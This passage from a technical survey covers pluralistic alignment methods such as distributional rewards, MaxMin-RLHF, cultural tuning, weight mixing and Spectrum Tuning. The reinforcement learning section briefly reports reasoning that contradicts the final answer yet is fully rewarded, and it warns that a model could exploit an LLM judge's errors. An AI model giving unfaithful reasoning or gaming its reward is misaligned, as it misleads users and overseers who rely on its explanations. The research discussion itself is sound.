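which is 2.07 at β = 4 and about β/2 for large β. RLHF and DPO do worse than this bound. If nothing keeps the model close to its starting point, their distortion is at least about β for large β and never more than the square of the bound, or 4.30 at β = 4.

When training keeps the model close to its starting point, as it usually does, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The proof uses a case where raters mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits these frequent comparisons at the expense of the rare comparisons between the first two, which are the answers the language model has to choose between. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, describe a reply by Oko and colleagues that limits the distortion to the order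 of β if the compared answers come from the starting model and the developer caps the fitted rewards. Exponential distortion is therefore a risk in some RLHF set-ups but not all.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee. It uses no reward model, and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in the pooled comparisons. For Mishra's cycle, that mix is 50% answer 1, 40% answer 2 and 10% answer 3. But in the two-group example it always writes x, because x wins 53.6% of the comparisons and the method can't recover information that the pooled data don't contain.

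### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, answer a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation s_a, and the chance of choosing it over b is

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large standard deviation suggests that raters disagree about the answer.

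One test of the method used an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for one half and 77% for the other, but only 53% when the halves were combined. The method therefore detected the conflict without labels showing which half each comparison came from.

A developer can then judge answers by the low end of their distributions. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Using the bottom percentile of a distributional model cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Judging answers this cautiously is less useful for reflecting values than for safety, because an answer that some people strongly dislike may be what another user wants.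 The distributions also don't show who holds which view. With only two answers, as in the two-group example, many means and standard deviations would fit the pooled 53.6% equally well.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead learns a set of reward functions whose disagreements match those of the raters. In the two-group example, about 54% of the functions would score x higher. Each function can be used to train a separate model, and the method requires no information about who the raters are. This preserves the split in opinion but not how strongly each side feels. Someone still has to decide which model should answer which user.

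### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, measured how a single reward model handles a minority's preferences. They used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences and varied the size of the groups in the training data.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
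| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

From 2:1 onwards, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than guessing would. An overall score could easily hide this. For a population with a 10:1 split, the last row averages 68.9%, about the same as the evenly trained model's 68.6%.

MaxMin-RLHF first learns a separate reward model for each group by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refitting the models and repeating. This sorted all the simulated raters correctly after four rounds, but it requires several comparisons per rater and a record of who made them. Reinforcement learning then repeatedly improves the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward.

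In tests on three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 as the judge, the MaxMin-RLHF models beat their starting model in 54.5–60% of comparisons for every group. Ordinary RLHF on data split 10:1 between majority and minority won only 45–46% for the minority groups. However, the MaxMin reward models appear to have been trained on evenly split data, so ordinary RLHF on evenly split data is a fairer comparison. It won 52–54% for the minority groups, against 55.6–60% for MaxMin-RLHF. The tests used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could be chance.

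One model can satisfy both groups when their preferences are compatible, as in another test of MaxMin-RLHF. The majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. In the earlier two-group example, no answer satisfies both groups, so the method can only divide the dissatisfaction between them.

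### The limit of a fixed policy

Under a fixed policy, the probability of each answer is the same for every user. The table compares three fixed policies with one that depends on the user's group. Each group's less preferred answer scores 0.

| Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always y | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| x two-thirds of the time | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
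| x for the majority, y for the minority | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

The third policy, which is best for the worst-off group, depends on where each group's zero is set, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't determine. Adding 3 to both of the majority's rewards wouldn't change any predicted choice, but the majority would look better off, and the policy would then write x only a sixth of the time.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a middle course, maximising total utility while limiting the harm to any person or group. If the majority must get at least 0.5 in this example, the best fixed policy writes x a quarter of the time and gives an average utility of 1.5. No fixed policy can average more than 1.6, even one chosen with perfect information about the groups. To reach 2.8, the model needs information about the user, such as their group or a value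 profile.

Brodkey and colleagues used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to test how much it helps to know users' groups. Their method learned from one simulated comparison per person and from overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They compared each group's average rating with what the best fixed policy for that group would achieve, using a ratio where 1 matches the best fixed policy and higher is worse. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with Nash learning on the pooled data, and 1.12 with coffees chosen at random. Pooled training therefore served the worst-off group worse than random choice did. The group-based policy still treats people with the same group memberships alike, so it can't serve someone whose taste is unusual for all of their groups.

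## Training a model to take values as an input

Developers can get past the limit of a fixed policy by training a model, or a set of models, whose values users choose later.

| Approach | Training data | What training produces | What the user sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-specific tuning | Survey answers or customs of a culture | Usually one model per culture | The culture |
| System-message training | Questions, each with several descriptions of a user and a matching answer for each | One model | A description in words |
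| Weight mixing | A reward model for each value | One model per value | The share of each model |
| Multi-objective DPO | Comparisons or scores for each value | One model per weighting, or one that reads target scores | Weights before training, or target scores afterwards |
| Latent user model | Several choices from each user | A reward model that adapts to the user | Nothing directly (the user makes a few choices) |
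| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | Questions with a perspective and a correct answer | One model | A perspective |

### Tuning on a culture

*CultureLLM* (2024), an early example of culture-specific tuning, trained a separate model for each culture on World Values Survey questions paired with that culture's typical answers. Users choose between an Arabic model, a Turkish model and so on. The training data also included automatically reworded questions with the same answers, which help a model recognise a question in different forms but add no new opinions. In search of richer data, *CulturePark* (2024) used conversations between language models playing people from different cultures, and *CultureBank* (2024) used social media posts about customs.

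The Value Injection Method, introduced in *From Values to Opinions* (2023), starts from a group's Schwartz scores instead of its opinions. The model learns to write arguments and answer questions as someone with those scores would. In tests on 28 countries and 100 social groups, the trained model predicted behaviour and opinions better than prompting did. The method trains one set of scores into the weights, so a different profile requires another round of training. The researchers had no Schwartz scores for individuals, so they could test only group averages.

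Later work found that survey answers alone are poor training data. In *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025), models tuned only on the World Values Survey didn't differ much between cultures, did worse on other tasks and lost factual knowledge. The models differed more between cultures when the training data also described how people should behave in particular situations. Extra tuning can also damage a model's general abilities. In *The Culture Funnel* (2026), a further round of tuning on cultural data changed accuracy on multilingual benchmarks by +0.2 to −5.0 points. The same researchers also tried adding cultural markers to the existing training data instead. They left the markers out of half the prompts, presumably so that the model would also work without them.

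When a model is trained on several cultures at once, its answers may stop depending on which culture the prompt describes. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tuned six small open models on survey answers from 14 countries. Each prompt described a respondent's country, age, social class and other traits. The models' answers became 1.7 to 11.9 points more similar to those of real respondents. But the average difference between answers for people from different countries, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from at least 17.5 to below 11 in every model. In one model it fell to 0.5, so the description hardly affected the answer.

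Both changes can happen together because a model can raise its similarity score by always giving the most common answer. If 60% of a group choose A and 40% choose B, a model that always answers A matches a random member 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the split matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The tuned models did choose the most common human answer more often than people did. The average difference between countries was 37.9 for real respondents, but a model given only demographics shouldn't be expected to reach this, because some of the difference comes from individuals.

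In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to keep groups apart by giving them partly separate weights. They freeze the main model and train eight adapters, small sets of additional weights. A router chooses two adapters at a time based on the text and a description of the user, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". With Llama-3.1-8B, this method correctly predicted 50.5% of answers to World Values Survey questions, compared with 45.3% for ordinary tuning of all the weights.

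Sun and colleagues argue that a model with shared weights has to average conflicting groups. Their proof assumes the model can only express single-peaked distributions. A language model can give high probability to two opposing answers, so the proof doesn't show that averaging is unavoidable. Still, *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) also reports interference between cultures. Its method, CultureManager, generates separate training data for each culture and task. It beat prompting and ordinary tuning across five national cultures and ten tasks.

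### Training on written descriptions

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a single model to follow a description of what the user values (*Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*). In their early experiments, open models were bad at this, perhaps because their training had used one generic system message such as "You are a helpful assistant".

The training data starts with about 66,000 instructions from existing datasets. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo generated three sets of preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. It then turned each set into a system message and wrote a matching answer, which gave about 197,000 examples. If the instruction asks for a Python function, one system message might describe a user who wants only the code, and another a user who wants several solutions with explanations. Because every instruction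 comes with three different answers, the model can't learn which one to give without using the system message.

The same data can be used for preference training. The preferred answer was written for the system message in the prompt, and the rejected answer was written for a different one. The model therefore learns to reject answers that are good but don't fit the system message it was given.

The resulting model, Janus, has 7 billion parameters. On prompts with new system messages, human raters judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 72.4% of comparisons and those of GPT-4 in 66.4%. However, many of the preferences concern how to present an answer. A request for several solutions is much easier to follow than a request to put security slightly above self-direction, so these results provide little evidence about trade-offs between Schwartz values.

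### Mixing the weights of several models

Developers can also train a separate model for each value and then mix the models' weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from one model and use reinforcement learning to train a copy on each reward. The mixed model's weights are

θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λ_Nθ_N

where θᵢ contains the weights of the model trained on reward i, and the shares λᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1. If a particular weight is 0.2 in a security model and 0.6 in a universalism model, a mix with shares of 0.75 and 0.25 sets it to 0.3. Users can change the shares without any more training.

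The usual alternative to weight mixing is to train a new model for each weighting of the rewards. With ten values and weights in steps of 0.1, that means training 92,378 models. Weight mixing covers the same weightings with ten trained models.

It works well only if the mixed model scores at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the separate models:

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_NR_k(θ_N)

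If the security model scores 0.9 on security and the universalism model scores 0.3, an equal mix of the two should score at least 0.6. Rame and colleagues found that this held in their tests, though nothing guarantees it in a neural network. They think it held because the models share a starting point and their weights stay close together.

When LLaMA-7B was used to summarise news, mixing gave nearly as good a range of trade-offs between two rewards, completeness and factual accuracy, as training a separate model for each weighting. It did slightly better on Reddit posts. But both rewards measure the quality of a summary, and they conflict much less than achievement and benevolence can. Giving a value a share of 0.75 also doesn't determine how strongly the answers will express it, so developers would still have to work out which shares correspond to a given profile of values.

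Multi-objective DPO, from *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023), produces similar trade-offs without reinforcement learning. The developer chooses the weights before training, so changing them means training another model. The paper's experiments used at most three objectives.

Controllable DPO comes closer to a value profile, because the developer gives the model a target score for each objective during training and can set new targets afterwards. *MetaAligner* (2024) used it as a comparison method but set every target to its maximum, so its tests can't show whether a model can hit a lower target, such as 3 or 4. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) combined DPO with adjustable mixing. The combination covered a wider range of trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity than DPO on mixed data, which gives one fixed compromise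 per training run.

### Inferring a user's type from a few choices

Some users may not want to describe their values, or may not know how. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that infers what a user wants from two to eight of their choices between answers. An encoder network turns these choices into z, a short list of numbers that represents the user. The reward model then scores an answer using the text and z.

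In the earlier two-group example, pooled training gave x a reward 0.14 higher than y for everyone. If z reveals a user's group, the reward model can learn a difference of 2 for the majority and −4 for the minority. Training maximises

average log-probability of the user's choices given z − β × D

where D measures how far the encoder's distribution for z is from a standard bell curve, and β sets how much this matters. The penalty discourages the encoder from memorising individual users.

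Tests on language models simulated users who each cared about only one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and chose whichever answer GPT-4 had scored higher for it. With GPT-2 and two types of user, the method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a single reward model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all users agreed, so with two types a single reward model could hardly do better than guessing.

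*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) repeated the four-type test with newer models, and the advantage disappeared. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 57.1% and a single reward model 57.4%. The encoder gave every user practically the same z. Kim and Kim suggest that the reward model learns to ignore a noisy z because it can predict choices fairly well from the text alone. They think the penalty then pushes z towards the same distribution for everyone.

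Their solution is to invent an opposite for each user, who makes the opposite choice every time. Training pushes the encoder to give the two users opposite average values of z, which it can't do if it produces the same output for everyone. With two further changes, accuracy rose to 62.2%, and training took less than 1% longer.

A z that differs between users isn't always useful. In the two-type test, the original method gave users different values of z, but its accuracy was 62.7%, almost the same as the single reward model's 62.6%. Real people also care about more than one quality at a time. And because z is a list of numbers, a user can't read or correct it the way they could a text value profile.

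### Learning to reason from a perspective

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, tested whether models answer better from a requested perspective if they reason first. They used two datasets:

- Value Kaleidoscope has 31,000 situations, such as stealing food to feed orphans. The model decides whether a given value, right or duty supports the action, opposes it or could do either. There are 218,000 pairs of a situation and a perspective.
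- OpinionQA has 1,498 US survey questions. The model predicts the most common answer in a demographic group. There are 91,000 pairs of a question and a group.

They tried these methods with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B:

- Prompted reasoning: the model reasons step by step before answering, without further training.
- Answers only: supervised training on the correct answers, without any reasoning.
- Human-written explanations: supervised training on an explanation followed by the answer. Only Value Kaleidoscope includes such explanations.
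- Synthetic explanations: the same, but with explanations by GPT-4.1 Mini. When GPT-4.1 Mini got an answer wrong, the researchers told it the correct one and asked for a justification.
- Reinforcement learning with checkable answers: the model writes its own reasoning and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

In the last method, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and training makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. If 4 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

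| Method (accuracy) | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen | OpinionQA, Llama | OpinionQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted reasoning | 62.4% | 65.5% | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Answers only | 77.1% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| Human-written explanations | 78.7% | 79.4% | – | – |
| Synthetic explanations | 76.9% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 81.3% | 72.3% | 70.2% |

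Reinforcement learning was the most accurate method in every column. It also beat GPT-4.1 with prompted reasoning, which scored 76.5% on Value Kaleidoscope and 66.3% on OpinionQA. But most of the improvement came from labelled data. For Llama on Value Kaleidoscope, training on answers alone scored 14.7 points higher than prompted reasoning, and reinforcement learning added another 4.0.

The comparison is less even for Qwen, because reinforcement learning started from the instruction-tuned model and supervised training started from the pretrained one. On OpinionQA, reinforcement learning beat training on answers alone by only 0.8 points, but by 13.9 points when every answer category counted equally. It therefore seems to have helped most with answers that are rarely correct.

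Training on synthetic explanations worked less well than training on no explanations. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan suggest that this is because supervised training gives equal weight to every token (a small piece of text). The human-written explanations were 20–40 tokens long, while the synthetic ones were often 100–200. A 3-token answer makes up about 9% of an example with a 30-token explanation, but only 2% of one with a 150-token explanation. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the reward depends only on the final answer.

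#### Whether the reasoning fits the answer

To check the reasoning, the researchers showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1,000 examples per dataset, leaving out the requested perspective. They counted the reasoning as faithful if Claude could work out the model's answer from it.

| Method | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted reasoning | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| Llama, prompted reasoning | 77.1% | 79.1% |
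| Llama, human-written explanations | 82.2% | – |
| Llama, synthetic explanations | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 77.3% | 70.3% |

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan attribute the low scores after reinforcement learning to the model considering several viewpoints. They read 20 of the unfaithful texts from Value Kaleidoscope, and all of them contained phrases such as "on the other hand". But reinforcement learning barely changed the score on that dataset. The score fell on OpinionQA, where they didn't do this analysis.

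One of the paper's examples suggests a less favorable explanation. The model has to decide whether autonomy supports diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In its reasoning, the model concludes that autonomy supports this "with some reservations", but it then answers that autonomy opposes it. That answer is correct, so the model would get the full reward. Training that checks only the answer does nothing to make the reasoning agree with it, and users who rely on the reasoning could be misled.

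The researchers also ran 2,000 reasoning texts per dataset through OpenAI's moderation tool. On Value Kaleidoscope, it flagged 10.05% after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.75% for the same model before training and 4.40% after training on human-written explanations. On OpinionQA, the rate rose from 0 to 0.15%. Nearly all the Value Kaleidoscope flags were for violence. Many of that dataset's situations involve harm, so some of the flagged texts may just be describing the situation.

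#### Labels and cost

Reinforcement learning matched the other training methods with only 10–20% of the Value Kaleidoscope examples and 25–30% of the OpinionQA examples. It reduces the need for labeled examples more than the need for computation, because the model makes 16 attempts at every question. The researchers estimate that repeating all their experiments would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about eight to ten days on a machine with eight of them, though training one model would take much less.

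The larger obstacle is that the method needs correct answers from the same kind of task to train on. The multi-model method Modular Pluralism can be applied to a new dataset without labels, but it reached only 63.3% on Value Kaleidoscope with Llama 3 8B. The reinforcement learning study tested the model on new questions but apparently on the same OpinionQA groups used in training, so the results don't show how well the model would represent an unfamiliar group. Written advice for someone with Security 4 and Universalism 3 has no correct answer to check against, so an LLM judge would have to supply the reward, and the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

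### Profiles missing from the training data

Even if each of the 197,000 system messages used to train Janus described a different Schwartz profile, they would cover about 2% of the 9.8 million possible profiles, so a tuned model has to extrapolate to the rest.

Suppose every training profile has either Tradition 5 and Conformity 5 or Tradition 1 and Conformity 1. When the question is whether to attend a family religious ceremony, the training answer is yes for the first type and no for the second. The model could fit this data perfectly by learning to follow tradition, conformity or the average of the two. These rules can give different answers for a new user with Tradition 5 and Conformity 1, and more examples of the same two types wouldn't help distinguish between them.

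However, a model doesn't need to be trained on every profile. If it only has to learn how values interact in pairs, its training data must cover 45 pairs of values with 25 combinations of levels each, or 1,125 combinations. About fifty carefully chosen profiles can include all of them. Surveys are unlikely to supply the profiles that combine opposed values, but a developer can generate synthetic answers for those profiles.

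Synthetic data is a common response to the shortage, and Guo and colleagues use it in COUPLE. But another model has to write the answers, and if that model lets the strongest value dominate or overshoots the requested level, the tuned model will learn to do the same. The problem is probably worst for rare profiles, where developers have no human answers to check against.

CuMA instead relies on similarities between people. Its router can choose adapters for an unfamiliar group because similar descriptions have similar numerical representations. This is reasonable for typical members of a group, but CuMA would probably treat the conservative Texan who cares about nature much like other conservative Texans. A developer could replace the demographic description with a value profile, but the adapters would still need training data from people like this Texan.

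### Balanced answers that no weighting selects

Even with plenty of data, a weighted sum of rewards can fail to choose a balanced answer. Suppose someone values achievement and benevolence equally and asks whether to take a demanding job far from a sick parent.

| Answer | Achievement | Benevolence | Weighted sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Decline it | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
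| Ask to work remotely part of the time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If achievement has weight w and benevolence has weight 1 − w, the first two answers score w and 1 − w. At least one of these scores is 0.5 or more, and the balanced answer always scores 0.45, so no choice of weights can rank it first. If the model was equally likely to give each answer before training, reinforcement learning with equal weights and the usual penalty reduces the balanced answer's share from 33% to 23% at k = 10 and to 4% at k = 50.

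Whether this is a failure depends on what the developer wants to maximise. A model that recommends taking the job half the time and declining it the other half averages 0.5 on both values, which is better than 0.45. But someone who asks once gets advice that ignores one of their two main values. Rame and colleagues prove that, if mixing reaches all the best trade-offs, their mixed models can be optimal for users whose preferences are a weighted sum. The proof doesn't cover users who want balance in every answer.

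In a weighted sum, a high score on one value can also make up for a very low score on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that enough helpfulness could outweigh a severe safety violation. A larger weight on safety makes this less likely, but enough helpfulness can still compensate if the scores have no upper limit.

One alternative is to judge an answer by its largest weighted shortfall. The Tchebycheff objective chooses the answer with the lowest value of

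max over i of wᵢ × (zᵢ − sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the answer's score on value i and zᵢ is the best possible score, here 1. With equal weights, taking or declining the job gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, while the balanced answer gives 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 and wins. Priorities still matter. Once achievement's weight exceeds about 0.65, taking the job wins.

This objective is harder to train with. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a review, explains that it can reach every kind of best trade-off, but its sudden switches between values slow training. A smoothed version worked best on the hardest trade-offs in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which tests resource allocation, not language models. The researchers also had to keep estimating the best possible scores during training because these were unknown. *Projection Optimization* (2025) breaks non-linear objectives into a series of weighted-sum problems,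 which take less computation to solve, and extends this method to several groups with different weights.

A non-linear objective can still fail to favour the balanced answer if the developer applies it to average scores. The model that switches between taking and declining the job averages 0.5 on each value, so its largest weighted shortfall is 0.25, lower than the balanced answer's 0.275. To favour the balanced answer, the developer has to calculate each answer's largest weighted shortfall before averaging.

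## How ordinary post-training weakens later steering

Most users can change a model's values only through the prompt, and nearly all of them use an instruction-tuned model because post-training makes models much easier to prompt. But post-training can also make a model worse at taking on views that differ from its usual ones, even when the developer never meant to train in any particular values.

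### Drawing out a skill and overriding a prior

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman et al., 2025) distinguishes two uses of examples in a prompt. Capability elicitation draws out something the model already knows. For example, a few translated sentences show a pretrained model that the task is translation, which it can do because it learned both languages in training. In-context steerability is the ability to use new information in the prompt to override prior tendencies. If the prompt contains ten of someone's survey answers and the model has to predict the eleventh, it must use those ten answers because it couldn't have learned who this person is in training.

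A steerable model needs to start with several possibilities and shift between them as evidence comes in. Suppose a model assigns a 10% chance that the conservative Texan cares strongly about nature, and people who care strongly are four times as likely as others to support a ban on drilling near rivers. Given that he supports the ban, the chance should rise to 31% (0.4 / 1.3). Three independent judgments like this should raise it to 88%. If the model instead starts at 0.1%, the same three judgments raise it only to 6%. Even if it updated correctly on the evidence, this model would keep treating him as a typical conservative.

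### Before and after instruction tuning

To measure steerability, Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks contain several judgments by one person, such as survey answers or film ratings. Others contain draws from a random process, such as a biased coin, or interchangeable texts, such as haikus. The model predicts each output from a description of the task and the examples before it.

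The study compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the number of significant differences across combinations of model and task.

| Measure | Comparisons | Worse after instruction tuning | No significant difference | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Spectrum Suite | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| Loss on free-text tasks in Spectrum Suite | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
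| Accuracy on ordinary capability tests | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

The outcomes published in the two accuracy rows sum to one less than the total. Two of the seven improvements on Spectrum Suite were in predicting which chatbot answer a person prefers, which is close to what instruction tuning trains for.

An unsuitable prompt format probably doesn't explain the decline, because Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats with each instruction-tuned model and reported the best one. The capability tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and other subjects also show that the tuned models hadn't become worse at everything. These tests are weaker evidence that the models still use examples well, because a tuned model may know the answers without them.

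The counts don't show how large the declines were. On five multiple-choice tasks that Sorensen and colleagues set aside for testing, the instruction-tuned models were on average only about 1% less accurate, in relative terms, than the pretrained models. The scores also average over different numbers of examples, so they don't distinguish a model that starts with a worse guess about a person from one that learns less from each answer.

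### Why loss rises more than accuracy

In one task, the model predicts a person's answers to the World Values Survey from up to 21 of their earlier answers. Instruction tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer, so the typical probability fell from 22% to less than 2%.

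The difference comes from overconfidence. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and both rank the right answer first 40% of the time.

| Probability for the favourite | Probability for each other option | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 40% | 1.33 |
| 99.7% | 0.1% | 40% | 4.15 |

Both models make the same number of mistakes, but the second gives its answer a probability close to 1 each time. Gemma's calibration error, the average gap between the probabilities it gives and how often it is right, rose from 0.015 to 0.223 on this task.

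Overconfidence matters little if a product uses only the model's top answer, but it matters more when a developer samples answers to represent a population or wants the model to ask the user a question when it is unsure. Rescaling the probabilities could reduce overconfidence without changing which answer the model ranks highest, so a rise in loss is weaker evidence of lost steerability than a fall in accuracy.

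The damage also depends on how the developer trained the model. On the multiple-choice and similar tasks, loss rose in all 50 comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, loss rose in 11 of 25, stayed about the same in 11, and fell in three.

### Less varied answers

Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied, as the persona tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo suggested. Sorensen and colleagues gave the models 22 tasks with many valid answers, such as naming a car brand or a prime number, sampled 100 answers for each task, and counted the distinct valid ones. The table shows averages over the three model families and includes models trained with Spectrum Tuning, the alternative that Sorensen and colleagues propose.

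| Prompt | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Given only a description, pretrained models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time, while instruction-tuned models produced mostly valid answers but repeated themselves. Adding examples improved the pretrained models' validity much more than it reduced the tuned models' repetition.

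The instruction-tuned models were also worse at distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with target distributions, mostly of human answers, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence averaged 0.083 for the pretrained models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. The tuned version was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on an artificial task about drawing from an urn.

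### How Spectrum Tuning works

Spectrum Tuning, a different kind of post-training, starts from the pretrained model and trains it on about 38,800 sequences. Each sequence comes from one source, such as a single person's survey answers.

1. The developer writes a description of the task, puts the examples after it in random order and marks where each output ends.
2. The model predicts each output in turn. Training counts the loss only on the outputs, so the model doesn't learn to write the description or the survey questions.
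3. In a fifth of the sequences, the developer leaves out the description. Training then ignores the first output, because the model has nothing to identify the task.
4. The model sees the training data only once. More passes could teach it to memorise particular answers instead of estimating how likely each one is.

For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading probability over every output that fits it. For later outputs, it does better if it also learns from the earlier examples. If the first nine answers come from someone who distrusts the government, the tenth probably will too. Each example in ordinary supervised tuning usually has one question and one good answer, which gives the model little practice at this.

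On tasks from sources outside the training data, Spectrum Tuning mostly matched the pretrained models' steerability without clearly surpassing it. Multiple-choice accuracy was about the same in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in three and worse in two. Free-text loss was about the same in 28 of 33, better in four and worse in one. But multiple-choice loss improved in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the World Values Survey task, for example, Gemma's loss fell from 1.50 to 1.36 with Spectrum Tuning, while its accuracy was 42.6%, compared with 42.1% for the pretrained model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from assigning better probabilities to answers rather than from predicting people's answers more accurately.

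Results for matching distributions were somewhat better. The average divergence fell to 0.069, with significant improvements over the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons and a decline in one.

Sorensen and colleagues later found that smaller training batches raised average multiple-choice accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms, though loss rose by up to 9%. They compared the batch sizes on the same test tasks, so the best results may be slightly overstated.

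Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a good general assistant. On a test of following checkable instructions, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma scored 41%, about the same as the pretrained model (44%) and far below the instruction-tuned one (81%). The Spectrum-tuned model also tries to follow any description, including harmful ones, so a public product would need additional safety training, which might reduce steerability.

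### Possible causes

Sorensen and colleagues suggest three explanations for the decline in steerability: instruction tuning may create priors too strong for examples to override, it may concentrate too much on tasks with one right answer, or it may overfit to particular benchmarks. They didn't test these explanations directly, but two of their other experiments are relevant.

In one experiment, pretrained models were trained in the Spectrum format on 3,900 sequences from ordinary capability tests, where each question has one right answer, and compared with models trained on the same amount of Spectrum Suite data. Average multiple-choice loss was the same and accuracy differed by only about 1%. But when given only a description, the models trained on capability tests produced 12.7 different valid answers, compared with 21.8 for the others. Training on single right answers therefore seems to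 explain the drop in variety better than the drop in steerability. This is a mild test, since commercial post-training uses far more data and usually includes reinforcement learning.

The other experiment applied Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models. The resulting models had slightly higher multiple-choice accuracy than those that started from pretrained weights, but 8% higher loss. A fairly small amount of further training can largely undo whatever instruction tuning does to steerability.

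#### Training towards one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested more directly whether training towards one set of values weakens steering towards others. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions that express opposite ends of a cultural dimension. For example, a teacher might assess students individually (individualism) or as a group (collectivism). They tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side at a time, covering both sides of six dimensions.

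With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the side they were trained on for nearly all new questions when the prompt named no perspective. As training continued, they also got worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side. The same happened with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model made it worse. The effect also appeared on questions about work and family, which were not in the training data.

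To test whether steering failed because the models couldn't identify which action expressed a given side, Dierking and colleagues also asked them directly. On most questions where steering failed, the models answered incorrectly. In a smaller set of cases, they identified the right action but didn't choose it when instructed to take that side.

The models that failed at recognition may still have retained the concept of collectivism. Both tests offer the same two actions, so a model that has learned to pick the individualist action regardless of the prompt would fail both. The free-text results support this reading, since some models that no longer chose the opposing action could still argue for that side, although further training weakened this ability too.

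A small amount of further training on recognition questions restored both recognition and steerability in Llama-3.1, from near zero to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained default. Dierking and colleagues note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, which may explain part of the improvement.

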